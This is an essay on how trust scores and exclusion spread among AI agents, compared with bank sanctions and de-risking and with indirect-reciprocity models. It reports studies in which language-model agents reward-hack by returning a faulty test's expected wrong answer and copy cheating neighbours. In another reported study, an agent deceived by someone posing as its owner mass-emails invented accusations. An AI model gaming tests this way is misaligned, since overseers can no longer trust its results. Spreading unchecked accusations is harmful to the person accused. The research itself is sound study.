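An excluded agent, like the translator whose score fell to 0.67 after the corrupted file, can't earn the good reports it needs to get back in. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the general problem the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will tend to correct impressions that are too good, because they keep trying the thing, but not impressions that are too bad, because they stop trying it.

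*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that agents underestimate a partner on average even if a bad impression only reduces later dealings. Suppose a translator is exactly average, and buyers score each job by how far it falls above or below average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each buyer orders two jobs. If their mean score is above zero, it orders ten more; otherwise, it orders one more. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59 per cent of buyers end up with an average below zero.

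The bias arises because later jobs dilute a good start more than a bad one. After two jobs with a mean of +1, ten ordinary jobs bring the expected average down to 2/12, or 0.17. After two jobs with a mean of −1, one ordinary job brings it only to −2/3, or −0.67. The bad start has four times as much effect on the final score, even though the buyer only takes an average.

More careful statistics only partly help. A buyer that uses Bayes' rule gives small samples less weight, and across many such buyers the estimates are right on average. But Denrell proves that when quality and results are normally distributed, most of these buyers still end up with an estimate below the average for all sellers. A minority of estimates are further above that average and offset the low ones.

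Public ratings show the same pattern. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with high averages attracted more new ratings than items with low ones. In the paper's simulations, this pushed averages down, especially for items with few ratings. Most rated agents on ERC-8004 have only a few reports, so they would face this problem even if every report were honest.

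A shared score makes it harder to recover from bad luck. When buyers keep their experiences to themselves, the others may still try the translator after it starts badly with one of them. If they all apply the same cutoff to the same score, they all stop using the translator at the same time.

Lost evidence can also spread from one agent to another when scores fade with time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a trust score that drifts back towards a neutral 0.5 when an agent has no new results. The distance from 0.5 halves every 30 days:

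*T*ₙₒw = 0.5 + (*T*ₗₐₛₜ − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

Suppose a translator with a score of 0.9 gets all its work through one purchasing agent, and buyers exclude that agent. The translator stops getting work, and its score drops below 0.8 in less than two weeks. If other buyers require a score of at least 0.8, it can't get replacement work from them, and its own subcontractors may lose work next. An excluded agent with a score of 0.2 drifts up to 0.35 after a month, but this drift never takes it past 0.5, so inactivity alone can't raise its score enough to meet the same requirement.

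Fading old evidence makes sense because an agent that was reliable last year may have changed. But a gate that does this will turn away some agents only because nobody has hired them lately.

### How far distrust should travel

Buyers can pass on a bad mark directly, without waiting for an agent to lose its work or those who vouch for it. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, tested how far such marks should be passed on, using data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and marked other users as trusted or distrusted. Of the 841,372 marks among 131,829 people, 85 per cent expressed trust.

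They compared three rules:

- **Trust only.** The method ignores distrust.
- **One-step distrust.** If Alice trusts Bob and Bob distrusts Carol, that counts against Carol. But Alice ignores Carol's opinions of other people, so the distrust goes no further.
- **Propagated distrust.** Distrust is negative trust, and the method multiplies the values along the chain. If Carol praises Eva, that now counts against Eva. If Carol distrusts Dan, that counts in his favour.

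Guha and colleagues combined these rules with different ways of following links and turning the results into a yes or no, which made 81 methods in all. They hid 3,250 marks, one at a time, and had each method predict the hidden mark. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15 per cent of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced set of 996 marks, half of them distrust. The table shows the errors under two of the settings:

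| Rule | Best setting, all marks | Best setting, balanced set | Simple setting, all marks | Simple setting, balanced set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% | 11.9% | 25.1% |
| Propagated distrust | 7.9% | 18.0% | 36.5% | 45.2% |

The simple setting follows only direct chains, such as "Alice trusts Bob, who trusts Carol", and applies one cut-off to the results. The best setting also uses indirect clues, such as two people trusting the same third person, and compares each result with similar people Alice has already marked.

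One-step distrust gave the lowest error of all 81 methods. In the simple setting, propagated distrust did much worse than always guessing "trust". Propagating distrust can also lead users to distrust themselves, if a chain with an odd number of distrustful links returns to the user it started from. But when the method gave extra weight to short chains, propagated distrust sometimes had lower error than the one-step rule.

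These tests measured how well each method predicted people's opinions, some of which may have been unfair. If Epinions users wrongly shunned a reviewer, predicting the shunning still counted as correct. The results support listening to a trusted party's warning and ignoring the judgments of the person it warns about, but they can't show how many innocent people each rule would harm.

### Penalties that shrink with distance

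A penalty can also travel several steps and get smaller on the way. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose this for software tools that AI agents use to run mobile phone networks. The three work at Ericsson, which makes equipment for such networks. If a tool loses *P* points out of 100, a tool *h* steps away that depends on it loses:

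*P* × 0.5^*h*

The penalty stops spreading after three steps. In one example, an antenna-tuning tool loses 18 points for a faulty update. Another tool that uses its recommendations loses 9 points, falling from 95 to 86, which is still above the threshold of 70 for extra monitoring. If it had started at 75, the same penalty would have put it under monitoring.

This kind of penalty reflects real dependence, since a tool that takes in faulty recommendations may well produce faulty results. Past praise from an excluded agent is a much weaker reason to penalise a translator. TrustFlow also limits the spread of penalties by giving flags against an agent far less weight than interactions with it.

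Sharma and colleagues prove that a single wave of penalties always ends, because it hits each tool at most once. But if every downgraded tool could start a new wave at full strength, the network would need some further limit.

### Punishing a ring without harming honest agents

Scoring methods that penalise colluders can also lower honest agents' scores. Marcianò's *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures* presents a method that aims to avoid this by identifying the colluders first. It flags two agents if they rate each other highly, their ratings of each other are similar, and the rest of the community rates them poorly.

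The last condition keeps the method from flagging honest agents that prefer to work together. In an example with twelve agents, agents 4 and 5 rate each other about 0.9, while everyone else's ratings of agent 4 add up to about 0.02. Agents 1, 2 and 3 also rate each other well, but agent 1's ratings from outside the trio add up to about 1.5. With suitable cut-offs, the method flags agents 4 and 5 and another colluding pair, but not the trio.

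One version of the remedy sets flagged agents' ratings of each other to almost zero and leaves honest agents' ratings of one another nearly unchanged. Another version, based on EigenTrust, gives all unflagged agents an equal share of starting trust, whatever their records.

The example is too small to show how often the method would make mistakes. Two honest newcomers that have dealt only with each other would look the same as agents 4 and 5. Discounting their praise for each other would be safer than excluding them, because it would still let them build a record with other buyers.

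### Hard gates and graded responses

Discounting an agent's praise and giving it smaller jobs are both graded responses. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends capping the value of low-trust agents' transactions and requiring oversight of them, while letting agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. In the Ericsson design, a tool with a falling score first gets extra monitoring, then loses permission to change anything, and only later loses all access. The tool is normally monitored for at least 24 hours before it loses permission to make changes, so a brief fault has time to pass.

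Graded responses reduce the hot stove effect because they keep some evidence coming in. In Denrell's example, the bias depends on how many more jobs the buyer orders after a bad start:

| Jobs after a bad start | Jobs after a good start | Expected final score (true value 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A single follow-up job removes about 40 per cent of the bias that a hard gate would cause, but some of those jobs go to bad agents. Denrell and March point out that any protection against rejecting good options too early also makes people stay longer with poor ones. An extra trial is cheap for a $40 translation, but not for a payroll agent that may have stolen money.

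Graded scores can also limit how far a loss of support spreads, but only if agents aren't excluded for falling below a fixed cutoff. Suppose that in the same ring, half of each agent's score comes from its own perfect record and half from the average score of its two neighbours. Excluding agent 1 sets its score to 0. Agents 2 and 10 then drop from 1 to 0.73, agents 3 and 9 drop to 0.93, and the others hardly change.

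If buyers require a score of 0.7, all nine agents remain. If they require 0.8, agents 2 and 10 are excluded and their scores also become 0. That lowers the scores of agents 3 and 9 below 0.8, and the whole ring is excluded after five rounds, as before. Buyers who raise the required score from 0.7 to 0.8 would therefore lose all nine agents, not only the two that first fall below it.

Agents can reduce this effect by giving second-hand information less weight. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) multiplies other agents' reports by a factor between 0 and 1, so that the reports can adjust an agent's own experience of a partner but not overwhelm it. This helps agents that already have customers, but not agents whose potential buyers have only second-hand information.

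### Evidence from AI agents

No published study appears to have measured an exclusion cascade among AI agents. The argument that one could happen is based on mathematical models, simulations, and data about people's ratings. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined some of the individual steps in AI agents.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether one agent's failure makes others suspicious of the whole team. Three copies of a language model and a scripted teammate played a series of escape games. Each knew the answer to one of four puzzles and could pay a coin to check another. An agent that submitted a wrong combined answer died, but if nobody submitted an answer, the game eliminated an agent at random.

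When the scripted teammate was always right, the four more capable of the six models tested made about 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. When the teammate failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its later checks at that teammate, compared with 7 per cent for its memoryless version. Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.1 checks per game, up from 1.3 with a reliable teammate, but aimed only a quarter of them at the teammate that had failed and the rest at agents that had done nothing wrong.

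The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate that had failed when two failures came in a row, but only 24 per cent when the two failures were far apart. An agent that fails several customers during a short outage might therefore suffer more than one that fails the same number of times over a month. Chen ran each of these failure schedules only ten times per model, and the agents could check their teammates but not exclude them.

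Agents can also spread accusations without checking them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it about an invented emergency involving serious accusations against a person. The agent emailed the accusations to its full mailing list and tried to post them on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated account suspension stopped the post. The accused was a human, not an agent, and the experiment didn't test whether other agents would then refuse to deal with that person.

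Acting on each other's reports can help agents cooperate. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents built on language models chose partners based on their own experience and on gossip. This sustained cooperation in three scenarios where it could otherwise have collapsed. A network that never acted on negative reports would lose this benefit.

The closest measured evidence on exclusion cascades comes from a study of how opinions spread. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) used a mathematical model and language-model agents, and found that a single stubborn or persuasive agent can sway a whole network. A false accusation might spread the same way. In the study, cascades were much less likely to succeed when agents gave less weight to unreliable neighbours, and the agents still worked well together.

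## How exclusion reaches associates: sanctions lists

Banks have long dealt with exclusions that extend to a party's associates. When a government puts a company on a sanctions list, banks refuse to do business with it, and the companies it owns lose their accounts too, even though they often aren't on any list themselves. Sanctions law contains several *association rules*, which count a party's ties to an excluded party against it. Economists have measured some of the damage done when banks go further than these rules require.

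### One list, thousands of gatekeepers

The best-known list is the Specially Designated Nationals List, which the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. OFAC chooses many of the names, and the State Department chooses others. Once a party is listed, US citizens and companies must stop dealing with it and freeze any of its property they hold, which is called *blocking*. Banks do most of this work. They compare customers and payments with a copy of the list and send possible matches to an analyst, who has to rule out innocent people with similar names.

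A party is either on the list or not, so banks can't choose their own threshold as buyers can with a trust score. A bank that misses a listed party can be fined even for an honest mistake, whereas a buyer that ignores a bad trust score may get a bad translation.

Bank of America agreed in October 2026 to pay $11.66 million over 475 apparent sanctions violations involving $14.8 million in transactions. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), most of the payments went through foreign banks that OFAC had blocked but that were still in the directory the bank's software used to choose payment routes. A few went through because a supplier's error had left the bank's copy of the sanctions list out of date for five weeks. In another case, an analyst dismissed an alert about a newly listed person who owned a business. That ownership made the business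 off limits too, but the bank kept its account open for 14 months and processed six transactions worth $340 in total.

### The 50 percent rule

That business fell under OFAC's *50 percent rule*. A company counts as blocked if blocked parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly, whether or not its own name is on the list. OFAC's published answers to common questions include these examples, in which X and Y are both blocked:

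| Who owns what | Result | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | A and B are both blocked | A counts as a blocked party, so its half of B is enough |
| X owns 25% of A, and Y owns another 25% | A is blocked | Blocked parties' stakes add up |
| X owns 25% of A and 25% of B, and A and B each own 50% of C | None of the three is blocked | A and B are both below 50%, so their stakes in C don't count |

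X's indirect share of the last company is 25 per cent in both the first and third examples, as half of a half in one and twice a quarter of a half in the other. But B is blocked in the first example and C isn't in the third. The exclusion passes in full from company to company until it reaches one that blocked owners hold less than 50 per cent of, where it stops. If X owned half of a company that owned half of another, and so on for five companies, all five would be blocked, although X's share of the last would be only about 3 per cent. The penalties that Ericsson's researchers proposed for software tools, by contrast, halve with each step.

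The rule also passes blocking only downwards, from owners to the companies they own. If X owns half of A, the owner of the other half can't get money out of A but doesn't become blocked, and neither do A's customers. The rule covers ownership, not control, so a listed person who owns 49 per cent of a company and runs it from day to day doesn't trigger it, although OFAC can still list that company by name.

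An equivalent rule for AI agents would exclude every agent run by an excluded operator. It would need reliable information about who runs each agent, which open registries lack. Even governments don't always collect similar information about companies. In March 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, stopped requiring American companies to report their owners, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes the final rule that made this change permanent in August 2026.

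### Secondary sanctions

The rules described so far apply to Americans and to transactions that pass through the United States. *Secondary sanctions* extend the risk of penalties to foreigners outside those rules. For example, a foreign bank that deals with a listed party can be added to the list or lose its accounts at US banks, even if it broke no law in its own country.

The threat works because of *correspondent banking*, in which one bank holds an account for another and makes international payments on its behalf. A bank in Armenia or Turkey usually needs a correspondent to send dollars. *Correspondent Banking Networks* (2019) describes how sanctions laws can forbid a bank from holding an account for a foreign bank that holds one for an illicit bank. The foreign bank must then give up either that customer or its access to dollars.

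Suppose bank Z is listed, bank Y keeps an account open for it, and a US bank closes Y's account as a result. Bank W has never dealt with Z, but it sent all its dollar payments through Y and now has to find another route. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) warns companies about this situation. A payment to a supplier with a clean record can still fail because of a bank several steps away that the company never chose.

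In September 2026, OFAC listed the Russian bank VTB for helping Iran evade sanctions (U.S. Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). The US had already sanctioned VTB in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the new listing probably matters most to banks outside the US that still do business with it.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The US Commerce Department has its own list of companies, and exporters need a licence to supply them with certain American technology. For years, the restrictions didn't automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so a subsidiary with a different name could often still buy the technology. In September 2025, the department adopted a rule much like OFAC's, extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

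That rule applied for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025 the department suspended it for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. The rule will take effect again after that unless the department acts. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the rule's status seems to depend more on diplomacy than on new findings about the risk affiliates pose.

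### Why banks refuse more than the law requires

A bank that accepts a listed customer may have to pay a penalty. A bank that refuses an innocent one loses only the profit from that customer. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is illegal, *g* the bank's profit on a legal payment, and *L* its loss if it lets an illegal one through. A bank that considers only its own interests will refuse the payment when:

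*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Bank of America's settlement averaged about $24,600 per violation. If a bank earns $25 on a payment and expects a $25,000 penalty for processing an illegal one, it should refuse any payment with more than a one in a thousand chance of being illegal. At that threshold, it refuses 999 legal payments for every illegal one it stops.

This calculation leaves out the customer's losses. Suppose each wrong refusal also costs the customer $1,000 in lost business, and the $25,000 penalty is a fair measure of the harm an illegal payment does. If everyone's losses count, the bank should refuse only when the risk is above about 4 per cent. Between 0.1 and 4 per cent, it refuses payments that ought to go through. These figures are illustrative, and a bank that expects most of its mistakes to go unpunished would be less strict.

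To reduce false alarms, Bank of America's software automatically dismissed any alert that exactly matched one an analyst had already cleared. This saved innocent customers from repeated delays but also let through some payments to blocked banks. The settlement penalised the bank for those payments, whereas no regulator fines a bank for delaying innocent customers. There is the same imbalance in suspicious activity reporting. US financial institutions file more than four million reports a year, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* points out that nobody has faced enforcement action for filing too many.

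Checking customers individually would prevent many wrong refusals, but if a proper check costs $500 and the customer brings in $50 a year, the bank will do better to refuse without checking. The US Treasury calls the result *de-risking*, which Davis Polk's *Treasury Department Publishes Its First De-Risking Strategy* summarises as cutting off broad categories of customers instead of assessing them one by one. According to Compliance Chief 360's *Treasury Issues ‘De-Risking Strategy’*, the Treasury found that the main factor in these decisions was profitability, which depends partly on the cost of compliance.

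*Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) notes that companies often apply sanctions to activities that the law exempts and regularly keep their restrictions after governments lift the sanctions.

### What de-risking does to bystanders

In June 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the previous record fine was $1.9 billion. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks around the world then reconsidered whether correspondent banking was worth the risk, and many ended relationships with banks in poorer countries.

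A survey covered 91 banks in 28 economies in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, North Africa and the Middle East. Asked for the main reason for the decline in correspondent banking, 37 per cent said that the business no longer justified the cost of extra checks, and 32 per cent said that correspondents had left because of stricter enforcement. Only 3 per cent mentioned lower demand from customers. ZEW's *Withdrawal of Correspondent Banks Slows Down European Emerging Markets* reports that the share of surveyed banks with trouble reaching the US payment system rose from 7 per cent in 2013 to 26 per cent in 2019.

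The effects went on to reach companies that used these banks. Borchert and De Haas give figures for exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey in a column reprinted as IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). They compared firms whose main bank had lost a correspondent with similar firms whose bank hadn't:

- The chance that a firm went on exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first and by 19.8 points after four years.
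- After four years, the affected firms' export revenue was 57 per cent lower than that of the comparison firms.
- Some firms made up for the loss with sales at home, but many others shrank, laid off staff or closed.

This is close to a measured exclusion cascade, although the last step differs from those in the ring of ten agents. Correspondents dropped local banks because the banks were risky or unprofitable, but the exporters suffered because they depended on a bank that could no longer make their payments, not because anyone had judged them. Firms suffered more if their bank started with few correspondents, just as agents with no spare vouchers were the first to be excluded in the ring. Smaller and younger firms also did worse because they found it harder to switch banks.

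The comparison depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Borchert and colleagues found no difference in the two groups' export trends before the cuts, which supports that assumption. But the study measures only the harm from de-risking and can't show how much criminal money the closed accounts would have carried.

Charities that work abroad and companies that send migrants' money home are also among the customers most affected. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* gives the example of Somali-American money transmitters, which nearly all banks decided to refuse. Banks could do this without a list naming the firms. A customer refused by one bank can try another, but when almost every bank refuses, the customer has nowhere else to go. Those affected also can't easily contest such decisions. In September 2026,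 The Canadian Press covered a report on groups that had lost their bank accounts. The report found "a near-total absence" of effective recourse for people and non-profits cut off over alleged terrorist financing.

One remedy would be to make small mistakes less costly for banks. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed focusing its enforcement of money-laundering rules on "significant or systemic" failures, in line with other US regulators. That would reduce *L* for an isolated error. But it wouldn't change OFAC's penalties, and banks would still have little reason to check customers who bring in less than the check costs.

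### The case for strict rules

If a ban covers only the listed company, its owner can evade it by quickly registering another, much as the operator of an excluded agent can register a new agent. The 50 percent rule prevents this without requiring OFAC to find and list each new company.

It leaves other loopholes open. For example, a listed owner can sell 1 per cent of a company to a friend and drop from 50 to 49 per cent. Regulators respond by extending the rules, as they did with the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could rent the same chips from data centres in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new licence requirement as a way to stop this workaround. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)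 explains that the rule applies even to a customer based elsewhere if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is in force while the affiliates rule, which is also based on corporate ties, is on hold.

Borchert and colleagues write that high fines appear to have prevented sanctions violations since the BNP Paribas case. Bank of America still had 475 apparent violations, but most came from faulty software and analysts' mistakes rather than a decision to serve blocked customers.

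It can be hard to tell evasion from ordinary business. In April 2025, Bank of America restricted two business accounts because someone authorised to sign for them had been listed. About a week later, the owner, that person's adult child, asked to move the money to an unrestricted account. Staff wrongly agreed and transferred $189,869 before colleagues noticed and blocked it. The owner could have been trying to rescue a listed person's money, or may only have wanted to keep the business running. Under a strict rule, the bank doesn't have to decide which, but it will sometimes freeze an innocent person's funds.

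### When association is evidence

The 50 percent rule exists because money paid to a subsidiary may benefit its owner, even if the subsidiary has done nothing wrong. For AI agents, the same reasoning justifies excluding all the agents that a cheat's operator controls. It doesn't extend to an independent translator that once worked for the cheat, so a buyer needs evidence that contact with a cheat makes an agent more likely to cheat before excluding the translator.

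*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems. Each problem came with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

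In one of the 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 free to choose. For several rounds, each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it.

Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

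The agents hadn't chosen their neighbours, so cheats seeking each other out can't explain the pattern. Copying is the more likely explanation, and another of Vaid's experiments supports it directly. There, a single cheat marked as accepted in the team's records raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

But a cheating neighbour isn't always a bad sign. Four of the 12 networks appear to have worked on a second problem, judging by their number of agents. In those four, every agent followed the rule in every round despite the planted cheater. The model matters too. In Vaid's team experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. These neighbours also read each other's code. Two translators that merely share a customer may never see each other's work, so the 44 per cent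 figure is weak evidence about them.

### Checking neighbours or excluding them

Vaid's results are a good reason to check a known cheat's neighbours first. At the rates in these networks, checking 100 agents with a cheating neighbour would find about 44 cheats, compared with about two among 100 other agents.

The results also give some support to temporarily isolating neighbours, because marking a cheat as bad didn't stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Hiding cheats from other agents might do more to prevent copying, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

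Permanently excluding every neighbour is much harder to defend. More than half of the agents with a cheating neighbour hadn't cheated. The habit of cheating may also be fairly easy to remove. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. An operator could therefore restart an exposed agent without its old conversation, and buyers could give it a small test job before trusting it with more.

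A permanent rule would also need a limit on how far exclusion spreads. In Vaid's more regular networks, where the agents sit on a grid, excluding the planted cheater's neighbours removes six agents. Excluding their neighbours as well brings the total to 18, and a third round to 36. If the rule applied to the neighbours of every excluded agent, it would eventually remove all 256.

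## Judging agents by how they treat the disreputable

The agents in Vaid's networks couldn't choose their neighbours, but an agent in a market can choose whether to deal with one that has a bad reputation. Other agents may judge it by that choice. Researchers study such judgments as part of *indirect reciprocity*, in which A helps B because B has helped others. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) describes it as a way to get cooperation when the same partners don't meet repeatedly, which is the usual situation for agents in an open network.

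### The donation game

The standard model is the *donation game*. In each round, one agent is randomly chosen as the donor and another as the recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or do nothing. For example, a translation agent might spend $1 of computing time to check another agent's glossary, which saves the other agent $5. The agents all gain if everyone helps, but each saves $1 whenever it refuses.

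In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed when reputation makes helping worthwhile. Suppose agents help unless they know that the recipient never helps anyone, and *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a helpful agent earns *b* − *c*. A freeloader pays nothing but gets help only from donors that don't know its reputation, so it earns (1 − *q*) × *b*. Helping pays better when:

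*q* > *c* / *b*

In the glossary example, helping earns more than freeloading only if donors know the recipient's reputation more than 20 per cent of the time. If they know it 10 per cent of the time, a freeloader earns $4.50 and a helpful agent earns $4. At 50 per cent, the freeloader earns only $2.50.

The formula assumes that reputations are correct. It also doesn't specify how refusing to help a freeloader should affect an agent's reputation.

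### Four rules for updating a reputation

The four best-known rules all approve of helping a reputable agent and disapprove of refusing one. They differ on how to treat a disreputable recipient:

| Rule | The donor refuses a disreputable agent | The donor helps a disreputable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | Bad | Good |
| Standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad |

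Image scoring judges a donor only by whether it helped or refused. Standing (strictly, "simple standing") also excuses a refusal if the recipient has a bad reputation. Stern judging requires that refusal and gives a bad mark to a donor that helps a disreputable recipient, much as secondary sanctions can punish a bank for serving a sanctioned bank. Under shunning, a donor gets a bad mark whenever chance pairs it with a disreputable agent, whether it helps or refuses.

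To see how these rules handle a mistake, suppose agents A, B and C all rely on one registry, which wrongly marks A as bad. Each agent helps only those with a good reputation. B gets a chance to help A, then C to help B, then A to help C.

Under image scoring, B refuses A and gets a bad mark. C therefore refuses B, and A refuses C. All three are now bad and will stay bad because they will keep refusing each other. Under standing, B's refusal was justified, so C helps B. A then helps C, which restores A's reputation.

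B might also ignore the registry and help A, perhaps because it has dealt with A before and knows that the mark is wrong. The outcomes are:

| Rule | Bad after three steps if B refuses A | Bad after three steps if B helps A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | All three | None |
| Standing | None | None |
| Shunning | All three | All three |
| Stern judging | None | B |

Shunning turns one error into three bad reputations whether or not B acts on it. Image scoring does so only if B acts on the error, but it also encourages agents to protect their own scores by helping everyone, including cheats, who then go unpunished. Stern judging clears A but penalises B for acting on its own correct view of A.

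### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for the best rules in the 2000s. They let a judgment depend on the donor's reputation as well as the recipient's. With two possible reputations for each and two possible acts, a rule covers eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Combining them with the 16 possible rules for when to help gives 4,096 strategies.

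Eight of these, now known as the *leading eight*, stood out. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, sum up their two main properties when all information is public: everyone cooperates, and no other norm can displace them. They agree on five of the eight situations:

- A donor that helps a good recipient is good, whatever its own reputation was before.
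- A donor that refuses a good recipient is bad, again whatever its own reputation was.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good.

In each of the other three situations, the donor can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. These include standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning, which both punish a good donor for a justified refusal.

Under these norms, an agent can refuse to help a cheat without losing its good reputation, and an agent with a bad reputation can recover through a single good act. But observers have to agree on who deserved refusal, or they will mistake a justified refusal for selfishness. The original models ensure this by giving all observers the same view of each agent's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that watches everyone and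 assigns reputations.

The theory holds up well under that assumption. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) worked out which norms are stable under public assessment even when agents make errors, and again found the leading eight (*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*).

The norms differ in how much help they produce. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, simulated 100 agents that tended to copy the more successful strategies. Recipients gained five times what donors gave up, and errors were rare. When all agents shared the same view of each agent's reputation, donors helped about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning.

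### When each agent keeps its own view

Suppose A, B and C each keep their own list of reputations and judge others by either the standing rule or the stern judging rule. A helps somebody, but B misreads this as a refusal. B now considers A bad, while A and C still consider A good.

Suppose B refuses A and thinks the refusal is justified. A and C consider A good, so they mark B as bad for refusing it. C then refuses B, which looks fair to A and C but unfair to B, so B now considers both of them bad.

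Under standing, the group can recover. All help counts as good, so B approves when A helps C. B will then help A at the next chance, which restores B's reputation with the others. Under stern judging, B sees one bad agent helping another and disapproves of that too. A and C go on helping each other and B goes on refusing them, which gives each side new reasons for its view. The split is permanent unless another error undoes it.

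Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight in this kind of world. Their 50 simulated agents each saw 90 per cent of other agents' interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Help was worth five times its cost. Each norm competed with two simple strategies, always helping and always refusing, and agents tended to copy whichever earned more. The norms with names did as follows:

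| Norm | Share of the time agents used it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | It resisted freeloaders, but errors still caused many refusals |
| Judging | 50.0% | Its users considered everyone bad and helped nobody |
| Staying | 24.4% | Agents that always helped displaced it, and freeloaders then displaced them |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | Freeloaders took over |
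| Stern judging | 0.0% | Reputations became random, and freeloaders took over |

The three unnamed norms reached 30.0, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent.

Simple standing can recover from a disagreement, as in the three-agent example, but it is too lenient towards freeloaders. It counts a freeloader's refusal to help another freeloader as justified, so a freeloader can get a good reputation without ever helping anyone. In a population where a third of the agents never helped, agents using simple standing thought well of 31 per cent of the freeloaders. Agents using stern judging did no better than chance, thinking well of 50 per cent.

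Consistent standing avoids this because a bad agent can become good again only by helping, even when the agent it helps is also bad. But the average rate of help under this norm rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Even when all agents used the norm and saw every interaction, the rate fell below 70 per cent once they misread more than one act in twenty. Hilbe and colleagues found that such groups always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate before they do.

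### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is for agents to talk to each other. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) reports that Hilbe's team already had some numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. In the model by Pires and colleagues, gossip means that a randomly chosen agent adopts another agent's opinions. After an average of *t* of these exchanges per agent, the chance that two agents disagree falls to e^(−*t*) times its value before the gossip.

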